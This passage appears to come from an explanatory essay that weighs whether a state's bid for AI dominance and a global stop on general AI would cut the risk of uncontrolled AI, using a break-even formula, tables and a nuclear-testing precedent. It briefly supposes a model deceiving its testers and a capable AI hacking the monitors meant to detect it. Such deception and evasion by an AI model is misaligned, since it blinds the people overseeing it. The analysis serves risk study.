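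Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening mainly because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how drastic any real solution would be. Another commenter pointed out that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be very complex, so a sufficiently capable AI could probably hack it. Turchin's AI Police would have the same problem.

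Critch's prediction about surprising abilities has come true, since general-purpose models have become extremely good at hacking. The effect of these abilities on governments is less clear. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

One participant in the debate suggested treating technical and political ability as substitutes. Someone would need no cooperation if they could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence in a basement, and no AI if every government obeyed them. Real plans fall between these extremes. A leading actor with narrow AI has less technical power than one with superintelligence, so it needs more cooperation. This counts against using narrow AI to force a stop on everyone, but narrow AI could still help check whether countries were keeping to a stop they had agreed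 on.

In the discussion of Critch's second post, "safer" also had two meanings. A project can be less likely to cause a disaster itself, or it can make a disaster from any source less likely. Early in the Covid pandemic, American regulators blocked many tests, which prevented harm from faulty tests but let the virus spread unnoticed. A country that gives up on dominance is probably safer in the first sense, but whether it is safer in the second depends on what others do.

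### How an attempt could make things worse

An attempt at dominance can raise the risk even if the leader never builds general AI. It may push rivals to gamble on building general AI, and if the leader relies on a general-purpose model, anyone who steals the model also gets closer to general AI. Rendall and colleagues note that at most one country can win a race, and the winner may not be the country that started it. A government that tries to win because it is worried about safety may therefore lose to a less worried rival.

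Successful dominance carries its own danger because, as Bostrom puts it, all the eggs are in one basket. When an ordinary state makes a terrible mistake, other states may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people can leave. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. If a dominant state decided that its own general AI was safe, no foreign government could demand another test or threaten to shut the project down.

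Barnett and Scher compare an American bid for dominance with a world much like today's, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. In their ratings, the American project lowers the risk of misuse by terrorists and other criminals from high to low, but raises the risks of war and of locking in a bad regime from medium to high. Their ratings therefore suggest that a bid for dominance that relies on advanced AI would not clearly reduce the risk of uncontrolled AI.

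### A break-even formula

Both arguments fit into one formula. It needs four numbers:

- r0 is the risk of an uncontrolled general AI if nobody attempts dominance.
- q is the chance that the attempt succeeds at every step, including the stop.
- rs is the risk that remains if it does.
- rf is the risk if any step fails.

The total risk with an attempt is then:

q × rs + (1 − q) × rf

If a failed attempt makes things worse (rf is greater than r0) and a lasting stop makes them better (rs is less than r0), the attempt lowers the risk only when:

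q > (rf − r0) / (rf − rs)

The top of the fraction is the extra risk from a failed attempt. The bottom is the difference between failure and success.

Suppose, using invented figures, that r0 is 20 percent, rf is 25 percent and rs is 5 percent. The attempt then needs more than a 5/20, or 25 percent, chance of success.

The scenario has four main links: the leader gains a decisive advantage without building general AI, its rivals don't act first to prevent this, the leader recognises and uses its advantage, and it imposes a stop that lasts. Splitting the first and last links in two gives the six conditions of the original scenario. The table assumes that every link has the same chance of holding, independently of the others.

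| Chance of each link | q with four links | Total risk | q with six links | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 24% | 2% | 25% |
| 71% | 25% | 20% | 13% | 22% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| 90% | 66% | 12% | 53% | 14% |

With four links, each needs about a 71 percent chance of success for the attempt not to increase the risk. If each has an 80 percent chance, the attempt reduces the risk noticeably with four links but hardly at all with six. Anyone can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps and giving each the same probability, so it is better to ask how likely each step is once the previous ones have succeeded.

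The result also depends heavily on how much harm a failure does, which is why the reaction of rivals matters so much. If a failed attempt raises the risk by one point, to 21 percent, the attempt needs a 6 percent chance of success. If failure raises the risk to 40 percent, the attempt needs a 57 percent chance.

Someone who thinks disaster is very likely anyway will reach a different conclusion. Suppose r0 is 90 percent, rf is 95 percent and rs is still 5 percent. A failed attempt adds five points, as before, but the break-even chance of success drops to just under 6 percent. Four links at 50 percent each give a chance of 6.25 percent, which is slightly above break-even.

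A commenter on Critch's second post identified this as one of the main disagreements, since people who expect disaster by default have more reason to favour drastic acts. A defender of pivotal acts objected to this description, seeing such an act as a specific solution to a specific problem rather than a desperate gamble. In terms of the formula, the defender believed that r0 is high because almost nothing else would work, and that a well-chosen act would have a reasonable chance of success.

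### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying the chances of the links assumes that they are independent, and they are not. Suppose narrow AI turns out to be either very powerful, giving each of the four links a 90 percent chance, or disappointing, giving each a 10 percent chance. If both cases are equally likely, each link has a 50 percent chance on average. Multiplying these averages gives 6 percent, but q is 33 percent, which is above the 25 percent threshold. Such a pattern is plausible for some links, because an intelligence system that exposed every secret would help the leader win, realise that it had won and find illegal laboratories afterwards.

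Other links conflict with each other. A more general model makes the leader more likely to win, but less likely to have stayed away from general AI. If the leader could win only in cases where it had not stayed away from general AI, q would be zero even if each of these two links had a 50 percent chance on its own.

The number rf in the formula is also an average over very different kinds of failure. A leader that spends ten years on submarine detection and finds nothing may have wasted its money without making uncontrolled general AI much more likely. A leader that frightens its rivals into a crash programme raises that risk far more. Nobody has good data on how often each would happen.

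More importantly, the formula counts only uncontrolled AI. A nuclear war that destroyed the world's chip factories might reduce that risk for decades, so the formula would treat it as an improvement. War and tyranny have to enter as harms of their own. One way is to measure them in the same units, by deciding how bad they are compared with an uncontrolled AI. With w for the expected harm from war caused by the attempt, and t for the expected harm from tyranny if the stop succeeds, the condition becomes:

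q > (rf + w − r0) / (rf − rs − t)

Suppose an attempt has a 10 percent chance of starting a war that would be a fifth as bad as an uncontrolled AI. Then w is 2 points. If a successful stop has a 25 percent chance of producing a tyranny that is also a fifth as bad, t is 5 points. The required chance of success rises from 25 percent to 7/15, or 47 percent, and four links at 80 percent are no longer enough. People who think permanent tyranny would be nearly as bad as extinction would require an even higher chance of success.

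### When do extra years help?

The figure for rs also rests on the unstated assumption that the stop leads to something better. A stop that lasts thirty years and then collapses gives people thirty more years to live, which is valuable in itself. But it makes an uncontrolled AI less likely in the end only if people are better prepared when the stop collapses.

Safety research therefore needs to succeed before the stop breaks. Suppose the stop has a 2 percent chance of breaking each year, after which the risk returns to 25 percent, and researchers have some chance each year of finding a reliable way to control general AI, which would end the danger. The chance that the stop breaks first is roughly its yearly chance of breaking divided by the sum of the two yearly chances. The table applies this to the earlier example, again with invented figures and without the harms from war and tyranny.

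| Yearly chance that safety research succeeds | Chance that the stop breaks first | Remaining risk (rs) | Required chance of success (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 4% | 33% | 8% | 30% |
| 2% | 50% | 12.5% | 40% |
| 1% | 67% | 17% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The original figure of 5 percent thus depends on the assumption that in any year research is four times as likely to succeed as the stop is to break. If instead the stop is four times as likely to break as research is to succeed, the attempt can never reduce the risk, because even complete success would leave it at the 20 percent the world started with.

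Yudkowsky thinks people might manage to control general AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. For decades, most neural networks used a function called the sigmoid, until researchers found that a simpler one, the ReLU, worked better. He suspects that simple, robust methods of controlling AI exist too, but that people will not find them in time.

A stop would give researchers years to work on safety, but not unlimited attempts at controlling a general AI. They could test their ideas on existing models and develop theory, but they could not check whether a method worked on a general AI without building one. Some people expect most progress on safety to come only when researchers can see what general AI looks like. If they are right, a long stop at today's level would achieve less than a shorter one later, when systems were closer to general AI. Stopping later is also riskier,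 because the leader might misjudge how close the systems were. Barnett and Scher, who favour an early halt, accept that the necessary research could take decades.

The winner would also have to want the research. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* distinguishes between external time pressure, which comes from competitors, and internal time pressure, which comes from within the winning side. An AI that shut down every rival project would remove only the external pressure. According to the post, there is also no research project dedicated to "alignment target analysis", the study of what goals a powerful AI should have. Extra years would do little to answer that question if nobody is working on it. Secrecy could also slow the rest of the research, since a winner that classified its AI work would keep its safety researchers from learning from outsiders.

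### Sudden progress after a stop

A stop can also make later progress faster. If it bans large training runs but lets companies keep making chips to run existing models, the number of chips keeps growing. Researchers may also keep finding better methods that they are not allowed to try on a large scale. AI researchers call this unused reserve of chips and methods an "overhang", and someone can use all of it at once when the stop ends.

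Suppose that without a stop, more computing power and better methods would together multiply the effective size of the largest training runs by ten every year. During a five-year stop, nobody carries out such runs, but chips and ideas still accumulate fast enough to triple the possible size each year. When the stop ends, developers could train a model with a run 3⁵, or 243, times the old effective size, which is equivalent to about 2.4 years of normal progress. They could make up those 2.4 years in the few months it takes to train one very large model, so the five-year stop would delay general AI by only about 2.6 years.

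The jump matters because developers learn from the models in between. If a model begins to deceive its testers while it is still too weak to do much harm, developers have a chance to understand the problem before they build the next one. A jump would take them straight from familiar models to much more powerful ones without that chance.

The real jump would probably be smaller than this calculation suggests. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train better models. Methods that look good in small experiments often work less well in large ones, and engineers who had not carried out a huge training run for years would have to relearn how. A stop that also restricted chip production and research, as MIRI proposes, would leave a smaller reserve and cause a longer real delay, but it would also need the more intrusive kind of policing.

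Nuclear testing is a historical example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and exploded dozens of bombs in about two months, including the most powerful one ever tested. The United States resumed testing within about two weeks of the first Soviet explosion. The pause had given weapons designers almost three years to prepare new tests. The three countries still reached a lasting agreement in 1963, when they signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

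A winner that ended its stop deliberately could avoid a jump by raising the limit on training in small steps and testing the new models at each one, but only if it still controlled the chips and laboratories when the stop ended.
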